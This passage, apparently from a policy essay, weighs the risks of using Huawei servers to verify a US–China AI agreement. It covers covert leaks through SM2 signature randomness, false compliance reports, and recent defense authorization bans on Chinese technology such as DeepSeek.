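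Isolation can't prevent every leak, because the signed reports must still leave the room. Each SM2 signature depends on a number that is supposed to be random, and a rigged chip could use that number to hide up to 256 bits (32 bytes) of data for anyone who knew the chip's private key. Stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take about 31 billion reports, or some 59,000 years at one a minute. But if Chinese intelligence had copied the encrypted model on its way to the site, a single report could reveal the key needed to decrypt it. The developer should therefore deliver the encrypted model by hand and use a new key each time.

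The risk depends on where the server is. China would mostly use a Huawei server in Virginia to check whether Americans were complying, so the main dangers to the United States would be a leaked model or a false accusation. The United States would use a server in Guizhou to check China's compliance. That server would hold no American model, but it might falsely report that China had passed. Isolating a server helps prevent leaks but not false reports. Since the exemption is mostly for machines on American soil, the supporters' argument addresses the larger part of the risk. It seems good enough to justify a small trial with models that the United States could accept losing, but it would not yet justify putting a leading company's newest model on a Huawei server.

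### Which way Congress is moving

Recent defense authorization acts have mostly added bans. The 2025 act restricted the Defense Department's purchases of semiconductor products from companies that supply chips to Huawei, even if those companies use no Chinese equipment. The 2026 act required the department to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems. It also restricted federal contracts involving certain foreign biotechnology companies, in a provision structured like Section 889. None of these provisions has an exception for verifying an international agreement.

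The DeepSeek provision allows waivers for purposes such as research and testing. Members of Congress who would never vote to let agencies rely on Huawei might accept a provision that let a national laboratory buy a few servers and try to break them. Congress would also know from those tests how the processors had held up before it had to vote on a treaty. Congress usually finishes the yearly defense act in December, so anyone drafting an exemption should first check whether the act for 2027 has added another ban.
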